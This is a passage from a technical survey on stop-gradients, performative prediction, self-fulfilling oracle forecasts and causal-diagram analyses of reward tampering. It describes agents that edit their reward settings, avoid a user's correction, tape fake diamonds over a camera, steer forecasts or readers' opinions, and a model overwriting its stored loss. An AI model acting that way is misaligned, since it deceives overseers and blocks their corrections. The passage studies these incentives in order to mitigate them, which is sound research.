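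The proof uses both assumptions. If P is not optimal, ΦᵀG need not be zero. If the gradient also flows through the target, dΦ/dt has an extra term that does not cancel, and Φ shrinks. Doubling Φ quadruples L, so under the full gradient the sum of the squared entries of Φ falls at a rate of 4L and keeps falling as long as any prediction error remains.

When a representation has only one column, conservation fixes only that column's length. Tang and colleagues discuss an environment with two states, each leading to the other 90% of the time. From many starting points, a one-column representation converges to equal values for the two states, so the encoder ends up unable to tell them apart even though the conservation result holds throughout.

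Conservation also doesn't guarantee that the representation becomes useful. Tang and colleagues prove that the rotation never reduces a measure of how much Φ captures about the transitions, but their proof assumes that the transition matrix is symmetric, the starting states are uniformly distributed, and the columns of Φ start at right angles to each other with length one. Even under these assumptions, training can stop at a poor solution.

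### Breaking the assumptions

Tang and colleagues tested the result in 100 randomly generated environments, using two columns that started at right angles. With a stop-gradient, an optimal predictor and a small learning rate, the columns stayed nearly at right angles. When they let the gradient flow through the target, the columns began to line up. The same happened when they kept the stop-gradient but added random noise to the predictor, and the columns lined up more as the noise increased.

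Larger learning rates also caused alignment, even with an optimal predictor. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, but a step of finite size α adds α²(dΦ/dt)ᵀ(dΦ/dt) to ΦᵀΦ, so the columns lengthen slightly with each step. If they lengthen mostly in a shared direction, they gradually align.

In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) extended the conservation proof to predictors that use the agent's actions, agents that see only part of the state, and slowly averaged targets. The proof still requires a linear encoder, an optimal predictor and no other training signal. They then tested agents that violated all three conditions, including nonlinear agents that also learned from rewards.

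In simulated-robot tasks, the representation started with 50 independent dimensions. With the gradient flowing through the target, that number fell sharply and the agents earned less reward. Stopped and slowly averaged targets both reduced the damage. In 20 grid-world tasks with rare rewards, however, representations trained on stopped targets still lost dimensions during training, though fewer than with the full gradient, while those trained on slowly averaged targets did not. The theorem covers both kinds of target, so it can't explain this difference.

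An optimal predictor isn't always desirable in practice either. Tian and colleagues computed one directly for BYOL at regular intervals during training on STL-10, a smaller image dataset. Accuracy was at most about 41%, compared with 74–75% when gradient descent trained a linear predictor. A possible reason comes from the one-weight network. If the predictor learns ρ times as fast as the encoder, then w² − p²/ρ stays constant during training. With a larger ρ, w escapes collapse from a wider range of starting values, but w also barely grows as p improves. The encoder needs to learn along with the predictor because the designer discards the predictor and keeps the encoder.

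Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks all parameters, can cause collapse despite the stop-gradient. Suppose that w and p start equal and that weight decay has strength λ. Then

dp/dt = p²[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − λp.

With σ² = 0.25 and λ = 0.15, the right-hand side is zero at p = 0, 0.2 and 0.6. A network that starts above 0.2 moves to 0.6, and one that starts below 0.2 collapses. If λ is above 0.2, the network collapses wherever it starts. Yet in experiments by Tian and colleagues, a small amount of weight decay raised accuracy on STL-10 from about 71% to 74.5%. They attribute the gain to weight decay keeping the encoder and predictor in balance and erasing the effect of their starting values.

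### A few samples that fit no class

A full gradient doesn't always lead to collapse. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, study a classifier that learns a vector for each sample and each class label. Training pulls each sample's vector and its label's vector together. The loss would be zero if all the vectors were identical.

Yao and colleagues first leave out the network and let training move the vectors directly. If every sample clearly belongs to one class, each label settles at a weighted average of its own starting position and those of its samples. Classes that start apart therefore stay apart, even though the gradient flows to both labels and samples. Nothing pushes training towards the collapsed solution, although it exists.

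Now suppose that a fraction r of the samples fit no single class and are pulled towards every label. They pull back on the labels in turn. Let vᵢ be the vector for label i and v̄ the average over all labels. When training comes to rest, the ambiguous samples sit at v̄ and the others sit at their labels, so

vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + rv̄.

For any r above zero, this requires vᵢ = v̄ for every class, which is collapse. Collapse is slow when r is small, because samples approach their labels at some rate γ while the labels approach each other at about γr. With 1% ambiguous samples, collapse takes about 100 times as long as fitting. Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained real networks on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling.

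They then added a predictor, a matrix W that they apply to samples and labels alike, and a stop-gradient on each target. For an invertible W, the vectors are at rest only if

W²(vᵢ − v̄) = (1 − r)(vᵢ − v̄).

With the stop-gradient, classes can stay apart in any direction that W² shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. Without it, separation would require a certain matrix to have an eigenvalue whose square is 1/(1 − r), which is greater than 1. Yao and colleagues prove that all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so the classes must merge.

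In this model, the stop-gradient slows the approach to collapse and also creates resting points that the full gradient does not have, where the updates are zero even though the loss is not at its minimum. The collapsed resting points remain as well. In the digit experiment, the stop-gradient kept the labels apart for all 200 passes through the data, but Yao and colleagues warn that random variation in training can still occasionally cause collapse, especially in long runs.

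### Removing a bad solution or failing to reach it

Collapse resembles tampering because both improve the score by changing the standard of comparison instead of performing the task better. A stop-gradient doesn't make that change less rewarding. SimSiam's encoder collapsed when trained without one, and it reached the lowest possible loss, lower than the useful encoder's. Choosing by training loss would therefore have favoured the version without the stop-gradient. Chen and He could tell which version was better because they measured accuracy on labelled images, and the encoder could not influence the labels.

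Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also compare views of different images and penalise the encoder for giving them similar representations, so a constant output scores badly however training proceeds. SimCLR has neither a predictor nor a separate target encoder, but it reached 69.4% when Grill and colleagues trained it. Without the comparisons between different images, the same setup reached 0.1%. Chen and He found that adding a stop-gradient and a predictor to SimCLR was neither necessary nor helpful.

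Changing the loss has its own drawbacks. SimCLR works best with thousands of images per training step, and it depends more than BYOL on the choice of views. When Grill and colleagues made the views by cropping alone, SimCLR lost 27.6 percentage points of accuracy and BYOL lost 13.1. A designer also has to know what the bad solution looks like to penalise it. That is easy for a constant output, but a policy may have many ways to influence a reward model or a monitor.

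A stop-gradient requires no such description, but its protection depends on how the parameters are updated. The conservation proof assumes that they change only by gradient descent on one loss, in tiny steps and with an optimal predictor. Training an encoder like SimSiam's comes close enough to these conditions for the method to work, partly because the encoder doesn't act on the world or try different outputs to see which score well, as a policy trained by reinforcement learning does.

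Whether the representation collapses also depends on how the encoder is initialised. A randomly initialised encoder already gives different outputs for different images, and conservation preserves that variety. It would also preserve a collapsed start, because if the columns of ΦᵀΦ all start out pointing the same way, they stay that way. By the same reasoning, adding a stop-gradient to a policy that has already learned to manipulate a signal does not train it to stop.

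## Predictions that change the outcome they are scored on

SimSiam's encoder could change its own targets but not the photographs they were computed from, whereas a published forecast can change the event it describes. When a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, savers withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. When a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up. A forecaster that learns from such outcomes influences its own training signal.

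Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a public economic forecast invalidates itself by changing what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still be correct. In terms of probabilities, suppose that reporting p makes an event happen with probability f(p). If f is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal at some p between 0 and 1. At this fixed point, f(p) = p, so the report is still correct after publication.

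### Stable reports and optimal reports

A scoring rule S(p, y) gives the score for reporting probability p when the outcome is y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. S(p, q) is the average score when the event has probability q. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q, reporting p = q scores better on average than any other report. Negative squared error, −(p − y)², is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models.

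A strictly proper rule rewards honesty as long as q is fixed. Here q depends on p, and the best report depends on whether the comparison takes that into account. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a term for each case. Their definitions cover any model whose deployment changes its data, but for a single forecast they are:

- A report p is performatively optimal if it maximises S(p, f(p)).
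- A report p* is performatively stable if it maximises S(p, f(p*)) over all p, with f(p*) held constant.

A report p* is therefore stable if it maximizes S(p, q) when a stop-gradient around f holds q constant at f(p*). Treutlein and Hudson show that under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f. For constant q, such a rule gives S(p, q) a single maximum at p = q, so p* is stable if and only if p* = f(p*).

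### A forecast with a little influence

Let f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p, so the event has probability 0.3 after a report of 0 and probability 0.5 after a report of 1. For squared error, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

where (p − q)² is the cost of an inaccurate report and q(1 − q) is the cost of the event's own randomness. With q = f(p), the total derivative is

2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)f′(p).

A stop-gradient around f removes the term (1 − 2p)f′(p) from the derivative, so the update stops where p = f(p), at p = 0.375. Without the stop-gradient, the derivative is 1.2p − 0.4, so the update stops at p = 1/3.

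| | f stopped | f not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Probability of the event | 0.375 | 0.367 |
| Cost of inaccuracy | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Cost of randomness | 0.2344 | 0.2322 |
| Expected loss | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The report of 1/3 is wrong, but it pushes the event's probability further from 1/2, which makes the event slightly easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the current data.

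The error grows with the forecaster's influence. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it differs from the true probability by f′(p) times the report's distance from 1/2. If f(p) = 0.1875 + 0.5p, the fixed point is still 0.375, but the loss is now lowest at p = 0, so the forecaster reports a probability of 0 for an event that happens about 19% of the time.

Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper rule there is an f whose only fixed point is not the best-scoring report. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated linear versions of f, the best-scoring report was on average a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

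For events with two outcomes, a designer could in principle change the scoring rule and leave the gradient alone. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that make the error as small as desired. But under any such rule, the penalty for a given mistake is exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it may forecast badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The stop-gradient doesn't require a special rule, because the fixed-point proof holds for any number of outcomes.

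### Training on recorded outcomes

Repeated risk minimisation is a formal version of ordinary retraining. The developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits a new model to them as well as possible, and deploys it. For a single forecast, the best fit to the current data is the event's current probability, so each round replaces p with f(p). In the example, a first report of 0.9 leads to 0.48, then 0.396, then 0.379. The distance from 0.375 shrinks fivefold each round. Repeated gradient descent takes one small step towards the best fit before each new deployment and converges to the same value.

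Neither method requires the developer to know f or to write a stop-gradient. During training, a forecaster reports p, waits for the outcome y, and differentiates (p − y)² with respect to p, which gives 2(p − y). On average this equals 2(p − f(p)), the stopped gradient. The software receives y as a recorded number, so it cannot differentiate y with respect to p.

Reinforcement learning on the same score leads the policy back to the performative optimum. Suppose a policy samples a report p and receives −(p − y)² as its reward, where y is the outcome. Reports of 1/3 receive a slightly higher reward on average than reports of 0.375, so a score-function gradient makes them more likely, and Q-learning also settles on 1/3. Both methods compare the rewards of different reports, which include each report's effect on the event. Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval as a way to obtain the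 stop-gradient version when the score is only a number.

How soon a policy finds the better-scoring report depends on how much its reports influence the outcome. In the example, the two average rewards differ by 0.001, so it takes about 150,000 outcomes per report for the gap to reach twice its standard error. When the slope of f is 0.5, the gap between reporting 0 and reporting 0.375 is 0.047, and about 300 outcomes per report are enough.

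Splitting the influence among many forecasters also weakens the incentive. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simplified prediction market whose published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, so a trader with a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the influence. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.2p and ten equal traders each optimise fully, they report 0.372 while the event has probability 0.374.

Stability also has practical advantages. A developer can check it by retraining on data collected after deployment and seeing whether the model changes. Checking optimality would require knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) lists this easier check as an advantage of stability, along with the fact that the main algorithms need only retraining.

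### When retraining does not settle

Stable points may be hard to reach. Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated risk minimisation converges to a unique stable point if ρ = Lβ/γ is below 1. L measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change, β measures how much the loss gradient changes when the data move, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For a single forecast under squared error, ρ is the largest absolute slope of f, which is 0.2 in the example.

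At ρ = 1 the method can fail. If f(p) = 1 − p, as might happen with a traffic warning that drivers heed, a report of 0.2 leads to 0.8, which leads back to 0.2. Repeated gradient descent with small steps still reaches the fixed point at 0.5. If the report is a single number, a developer can also find a fixed point of any continuous f by repeatedly halving an interval that must contain one.

For models with many parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete even when ρ is barely above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that computer scientists doubt can be solved efficiently. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

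One of their reductions shows why weak feedback doesn't help. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data respond to parameters x according to

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

Then g(x) = x exactly when T(x) = x, so a stable model solves the original problem. A small λ brings ρ close to 1, but it also shrinks the gap between x and g(x) to λ times the gap between x and T(x). As ρ gets closer to 1, finding a stable point is hard only at finer precision.

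There may also be no stable model when f jumps. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 1/2, and the help always works, while students without it always drop out. A prediction above 1/2 makes the true risk 0, and any other prediction makes it 1. No prediction is therefore correct, and repeated risk minimisation alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses the same mathematical example and notes that graduation rates in real Wisconsin schools jump at such a cutoff.

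Their solution is to let the developer use a mixture, choosing at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that any no-regret algorithm, a class that includes common forms of gradient descent, yields a stable mixture however people respond to the predictions. This avoids the hardness result, which concerns single models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same authors, exponentially reduces the number of deployments needed for high precision. It also shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in a mixture found by its new method gives a single stable model.

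In a stable mixture, unlike at a fixed point, individual predictions may not match the probability of the outcomes they lead to. In the school example, a mixture that predicts 0.50 for half the students and 0.51 for the rest is almost stable, because half of the students drop out and no single prediction would do noticeably better. But every student given 0.50 drops out and every student given 0.51 stays in school, so the predictions are right on average but off by about 0.5 for each student.

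### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

An oracle, in the literature on AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's oracle that forecasts a bank run, where

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If gradients are stopped at f, training moves a report that starts below 0.6 down to 0.1 and one that starts above 0.6 up to 0.9. Both results are accurate, with an expected loss of 0.09. If gradients flow through f, the lowest loss is at p = 1, where the oracle reports that a run is certain. A run then follows with probability 0.946, and the expected loss is only 0.054.

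The main case for stopped oracles is that their stable reports are accurate, so readers can base decisions on them, and that training does not favour fixed points that make the world more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson consider selecting for predictability dangerous in a very capable system, since the most predictable futures may be ones in which people are dead or no longer in control. Accurate reports also make it useful to ensure that there is only one fixed point and that it is safe.

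An accurate forecast can still do harm. An oracle that starts at 0.65 ends up reporting a 90% risk of a bank run, and the risk is that high because of the report. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events can always be achieved efficiently, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. With the stop-gradient, the oracle's starting point determines whether the risk ends up at 10% or 90%, and nobody selected that starting point for its effect on the bank. This is probably safer than selecting for predictability, but it doesn't protect the bank's customers.

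### Whether the trained model respects the stop-gradient

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) places the stopped oracle in a wider class of systems that optimise through some channels of influence and ignore others. For example, when a good forecaster's belief doesn't match the world, the forecaster changes the belief, even though changing the world would also remove the mismatch. Demski asks why training would produce such one-way optimisation when a learner that used every channel could score better.

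Demski tentatively answers that most learning works this way by default. Suppose a network could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made a later question much easier. The gradient from the earlier question weakens the parts of the network that do this. The gradient from the later question strengthens whichever parts used the easy answer, whether or not they helped to create it. Parts that use the easy answer without helping to create it avoid the earlier penalty, so they have an advantage and the manipulation tends to disappear. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection when it credits an action with rewards that arrive later.

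Demski presents the argument as rough intuition and does not claim that it rules out models that pursue goals of their own. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai describes a model trained by supervised learning whose goal is a low number in the memory location that stores its loss. It would answer questions well until it became capable enough to overwrite that memory. Another commenter doubts that training would produce this goal, which requires a detailed model of the computer, and expects simpler ones. The two disagree about whether long training on varied data would eventually favour the more complicated goal because it gives a lower loss.

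A model can also give self-fulfilling answers without aiming to influence the world. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider an oracle trained on historical data, which its reports could not have affected. A model that ignores the consequences of its reports can have the same training loss as one that takes them into account, so the data do not determine which one results. Even a model that ignores them may have to predict a world that contains a copy of itself. The copy's forecast depends on another copy, and so on, so a consistent answer must be a fixed point. If investors trust the oracle, forecasts of rising and falling share prices can both be consistent, and the stop-gradient does not determine which one the model's reasoning reaches.

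Hudson and Treutlein also discuss counterfactual oracles, which learn only from questions whose answers the operators kept hidden until the outcome was known. Hiding an answer removes its influence on the outcome, rather than just the derivative of that influence, so even reinforcement learning on those questions could not exploit it. But operators who want an answer may reword the question, ask it again and act on the reply, which restores the influence. Using several oracles can also restore it. If two companies each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle may treat its own forecast as hidden but the other's as public. Then the only mutually consistent pairs of forecasts are fixed points.

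## Causal diagrams of reward tampering

Hiding an oracle's answer cuts a causal link in the world. To cut the right links, a designer has to know which parts of the world a policy could use to raise its score. Causal influence diagrams are graphs that help the designer work this out before training starts. They grew out of influence diagrams, which analysts drew to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a system that maximises a score will behave. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, polarising recommenders, deception and manipulation among the problems modelled this way.

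### Reading an incentive from a graph

The diagrams describe an agent, which here means a policy together with the procedure that selects it. A decision node, drawn as a square, is a choice the agent makes. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number the agent tries to maximize on average. All other variables are chance nodes, drawn as circles. An arrow into a chance or utility node means direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node means the agent can observe the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

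In one example from *Agent Incentives*, a recommender chooses posts, and its utility is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people click on what interests them. A longer path runs from posts to the reader's opinions to clicks. The designers want the recommender to get clicks only through the direct path.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of an incentive to use the longer path. Suppose a calm reader clicks on 4 in 100 calm posts and 3 in 100 emotional ones. Emotional posts also agitate the reader, and an agitated reader clicks on 5 in 100 of them. The emotional post is then the best choice, with a score of 5. If the recommender showed that post but the reader kept the opinions that a calm post would have left, the score would be 3. Because the score changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions.

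In general, let X be a variable, U the total utility and o what the agent observes. Write U_X(d) for the utility when X takes the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else follows the agent's actual decision. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U_X(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains this by splitting the decision into two copies, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through X affects utility.

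This incentive is simpler to test on the graph. A diagram with one decision admits it on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because if no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every d, and if no path leads from X to utility, changing X does not affect utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

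A path in the diagram proves only that some choice of parameters along it would create an incentive. If opinions had no effect on clicks, for example, the diagram could still contain a path through them, but there would be no incentive. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to rule incentives out. This relies on the arrows missing from the diagram, and each missing arrow is an assumption that the designer has to defend.

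*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gave an earlier version of the test, which required only a path from X to utility. That version picked out everything the agent would gain from controlling, including things it could not control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Requiring the path to start at the decision removes such cases.

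The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it ignores side effects, so an agent may change X under every optimal policy and still have no incentive on X. The test can also mislead when another part of the system is learning. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a policy whose utility is a critic's estimate. The estimate depends on the action but not on what happens afterwards, so no path from the action to the utility runs through the later state of the world. Yet the policy acts as if it were trying to control that state, because training has fitted the critic to the rewards that followed earlier actions.

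### A gridworld with an editable reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study tampering on a small board where an agent moves one square at a time and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at step t is

R_t = a_t × (diamonds in the goal) + b_t × (rocks in the goal),

where the settings a_t and b_t are each +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended settings are a = +1 and b = −1. The game starts with them the wrong way round. Two squares on the board flip one setting each when the agent steps on them, and a third square, the user's, resets both to their intended values.

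A standard agent maximises the reward it receives. In the diagram, paths run from its actions through the settings to later rewards, so the diagram can't rule out an incentive to tamper, and this game has one. The agent earns the most reward by setting both a and b to +1 and gathering everything. One diamond and one rock in the goal then earn 2 per step, although their intended reward is 0.

Whether this counts as tampering depends on how the designer describes the board. In an ordinary model of the game, the setting squares are like any others, and stepping on them is good play. Everitt and colleagues therefore ask the designer to mark part of the world as the reward function and to state the conditions under which it should come to match the intended one. Here the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the setting squares. An agent that meets such conditions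 can still earn unintended reward by exploiting a badly written reward function without changing it. This is reward hacking without tampering, and none of the designs below prevents it.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

One remedy goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, the agent predicts the future states S_t that each plan would lead to, and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. With Θ_t for the settings at step t, it maximises

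Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ_t).

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. A plan that sets both a and b to +1 no longer gets extra reward, because the agent scores the resulting rocks and diamonds with the old settings.

The agent's objective changes whenever the settings do. It might push rocks into the goal for a while and then, after a correction, push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency. The agent's behaviour depends on whether its plans take these changes into account.

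A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow the later settings. At the start of the game, rocks score +1 and diamonds −1. If the agent passes the user, the settings will change and it will later gather diamonds, which lose points under the current settings. It therefore avoids the user and fills the goal with rocks. In the diagram, the path runs from the agent's action to the next settings, then to its next action, and then to the state scored under the old settings.

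A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would always follow the current settings. It expects to gather rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour to avoid the user. The user's square lies directly below the starting square, on the way to the rocks, so the agent steps on it. This corrects the settings, and from the next step the agent plans with them and gathers diamonds.

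The board's layout helps here because the TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to avoid or seek correction, and it could have kept gathering rocks if the user had been in a far corner. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two designs by asking whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that Q-learning, whose target assumes the best next action by current estimates, may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of SARSA, whose target uses the agent's actual next action, may be TI-considering.

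The proofs rely on three kinds of missing arrow:

- The reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is uninformative if it carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
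- It is state-based if it scores only the state of the world and not the later settings of the reward function itself.

### Learning the reward function without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but never prepares for them. Uninfluenceable learning is meant to produce an agent that does both. The agent learns the reward function from the user, and the learning process is designed so that no action can change what the agent should expect to conclude about that function.

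A direct learning agent uses Bayesian statistics to infer the intended reward function, Θ*, which is fixed but unknown. Its utility depends on Θ*, and the user's corrections are evidence about Θ*. Altering a correction can't change Θ*. The evidence affects utility only through the agent's own later decisions, so the agent can gain from influencing the evidence only by making it more informative. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user's updates visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

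An agent that infers Θ* from corrections needs a formula for how likely each correction would be under each possible Θ*. The agent never observes Θ*, so it can't learn the formula from its data, and the designer has to supply it. If the formula is wrong, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Such an agent is also easy to program incorrectly. If it scores all future plans with its current best guess of Θ*, it becomes a TI-ignoring agent, because that guess leaves out what it would learn along the way.

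A counterfactual agent avoids the formula by estimating what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then maximises that reward function in the real world. The agent has to predict how the user would have responded, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

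| Agent | Incentive it may still have | Assumptions about the reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | To tamper with the reward function | None |
| Current reward, TI-considering | To preserve the reward function | Private, uninformative, state-based |
| Current reward, TI-ignoring | None on the reward function | Private, state-based |
| Direct learning | To make the user's data more informative | The same three, applied to the user's data |
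| Counterfactual | To make the reward function more informative about its counterfactual version | Private, uninformative, state-based |

Everitt and colleagues note that even an incentive to gather information could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. They propose combining the designs, so that the agent learns about the reward function but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. The user could then switch the learning off if it went wrong.

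An agent can also falsify the inputs to its reward function. In another version of the gridworld, the reward depends on the diamonds in the agent's view, and the agent can add fake ones, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy, from Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the image. If the agent remembers adding the fakes, its beliefs still record where the real diamonds are. A TI-ignoring agent rewarded this way has no incentive to corrupt its own world model, provided that the model is private and the reward function is fixed. The remedy works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, which is hard to ensure when the beliefs are a neural network's internal activations.

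### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea from reward functions to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a tool. They call such a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and if deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. Examples include a reader's political beliefs and a market price that a trading program could profit from moving but that is illegal to manipulate.

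Divide the world into a delicate part Z and the rest, and choose a default action ā. The agent then scores an action a by the reward that would follow if it took a but Z developed as it would have under ā:

U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a)).

Z(ā) does not depend on a, so no path in this objective's diagram runs from the action through Z. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

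The designer has to supply Z(ā), which Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution of the delicate state. The most principled way is to simulate a trusted policy and record what happens to Z. A simpler way is to write a rule for how Z usually changes, and the simplest is to hold Z at its present value. In every case, the supplied value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, because that would restore the causal path through Z.

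Several earlier designs fit this scheme. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value, and the counterfactual agent simulates a harmless policy. Decoupled approval uses the policy itself as the default but draws a separate action from it. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the reader's original opinions. With the invented numbers, the calm post would then receive a reward of 4 and the emotional one 3. But if the designer trained that model on readers whom earlier posts had agitated, it could predict 5 for the emotional post and restore the incentive.

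Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | No further reward |

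A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and holds it at its present value when comparing plans. It therefore calculates that the person would still be on the short path after it barges and that this path would earn nothing, so it chooses the long path for a reward of 1.

If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the present value is "river" and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that chose a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. It averaged 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting a penalty of 11 each time it barged. The standard agent scores −1 with the same penalty. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write such a penalty, though in this toy example a designer could have trained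 with it. The method gives the agent no incentive either to cause accidents or to prevent them.

### Deleted paths and stopped gradients

Deleting a path resembles applying a stop-gradient. Suppose the score is g(a, z(a)), where z is a signal that depends on the action a. The path-specific score g(a, z(ā)) holds z at its value for a fixed reference action ā, so no gradient flows through z, as with a stop-gradient. When a equals ā, the two methods give the same value and the same gradient.

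Away from that point they differ, because the path-specific objective changes the score itself. In the earlier example with the signal 2x, a default of x = 0 fixes the signal at 0, so a score-function update converges to the task's optimum, θ = 1. An outer loop that selects policies by this score also ranks x = 1 above x = 2. The stop-gradient failed in both cases because it changes only one update rule and leaves the incentive in the objective.

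The path-specific objective also depends on the choice of default, which a stop-gradient does not have. The earlier forecaster's report p gives an event the probability 0.3 + 0.2p. With a default report of 0.9, the path-specific objective treats that probability as fixed at 0.48, so the best report is 0.48. Publishing that report changes the probability, so the report is no longer accurate. To reach the accurate report, as a stop-gradient does, a designer would have to reset the default to the latest report each round, which is repeated risk minimisation.

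Editing the objective also requires far more knowledge than applying a stop-gradient, for which a programmer only has to find the signal in the code. To delete a path, a designer has to decide which part of the world is delicate, observe it, and predict how it would have behaved under another action.

Beyond a single time step, even unlimited experiments can't supply that prediction. Suppose a recommendation changes both how often someone visits a site and what they believe, and visits also shape later beliefs. The objective combines the visits that follow the actual recommendation with the beliefs that would have followed the visits under the default. No experiment can make the same person visit at two rates at once. A simulator can compute both histories with the same random numbers and combine them, but without one the designer has to add assumptions that no experiment can check. Farquhar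 and colleagues point out that a poor estimate of Z(ā) still removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action. The agent may then pursue the rest of its task less well.

Removing the incentive also does not guarantee that the delicate state is safe. A recommender with no incentive to change beliefs can still radicalise readers if the posts that most interest them are also radicalising. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if actions not meant to affect it are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable states. In their recommender simulation, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. They argue that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function's code, which an agent is unlikely to rewrite by accident, but they know of no general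 way to prove it.

### Modification-Considering Value Learning

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn the idea of judging changes by current values into a training method. It wraps around a learner that stores its experience and trains a critic on it, such as a variant of DQN. Each stored item, a transition, records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The method decides which transitions the learner may store:

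1. If the reward in a new transition is close to what a learned reward model predicts, the program stores it. Otherwise it runs a check.
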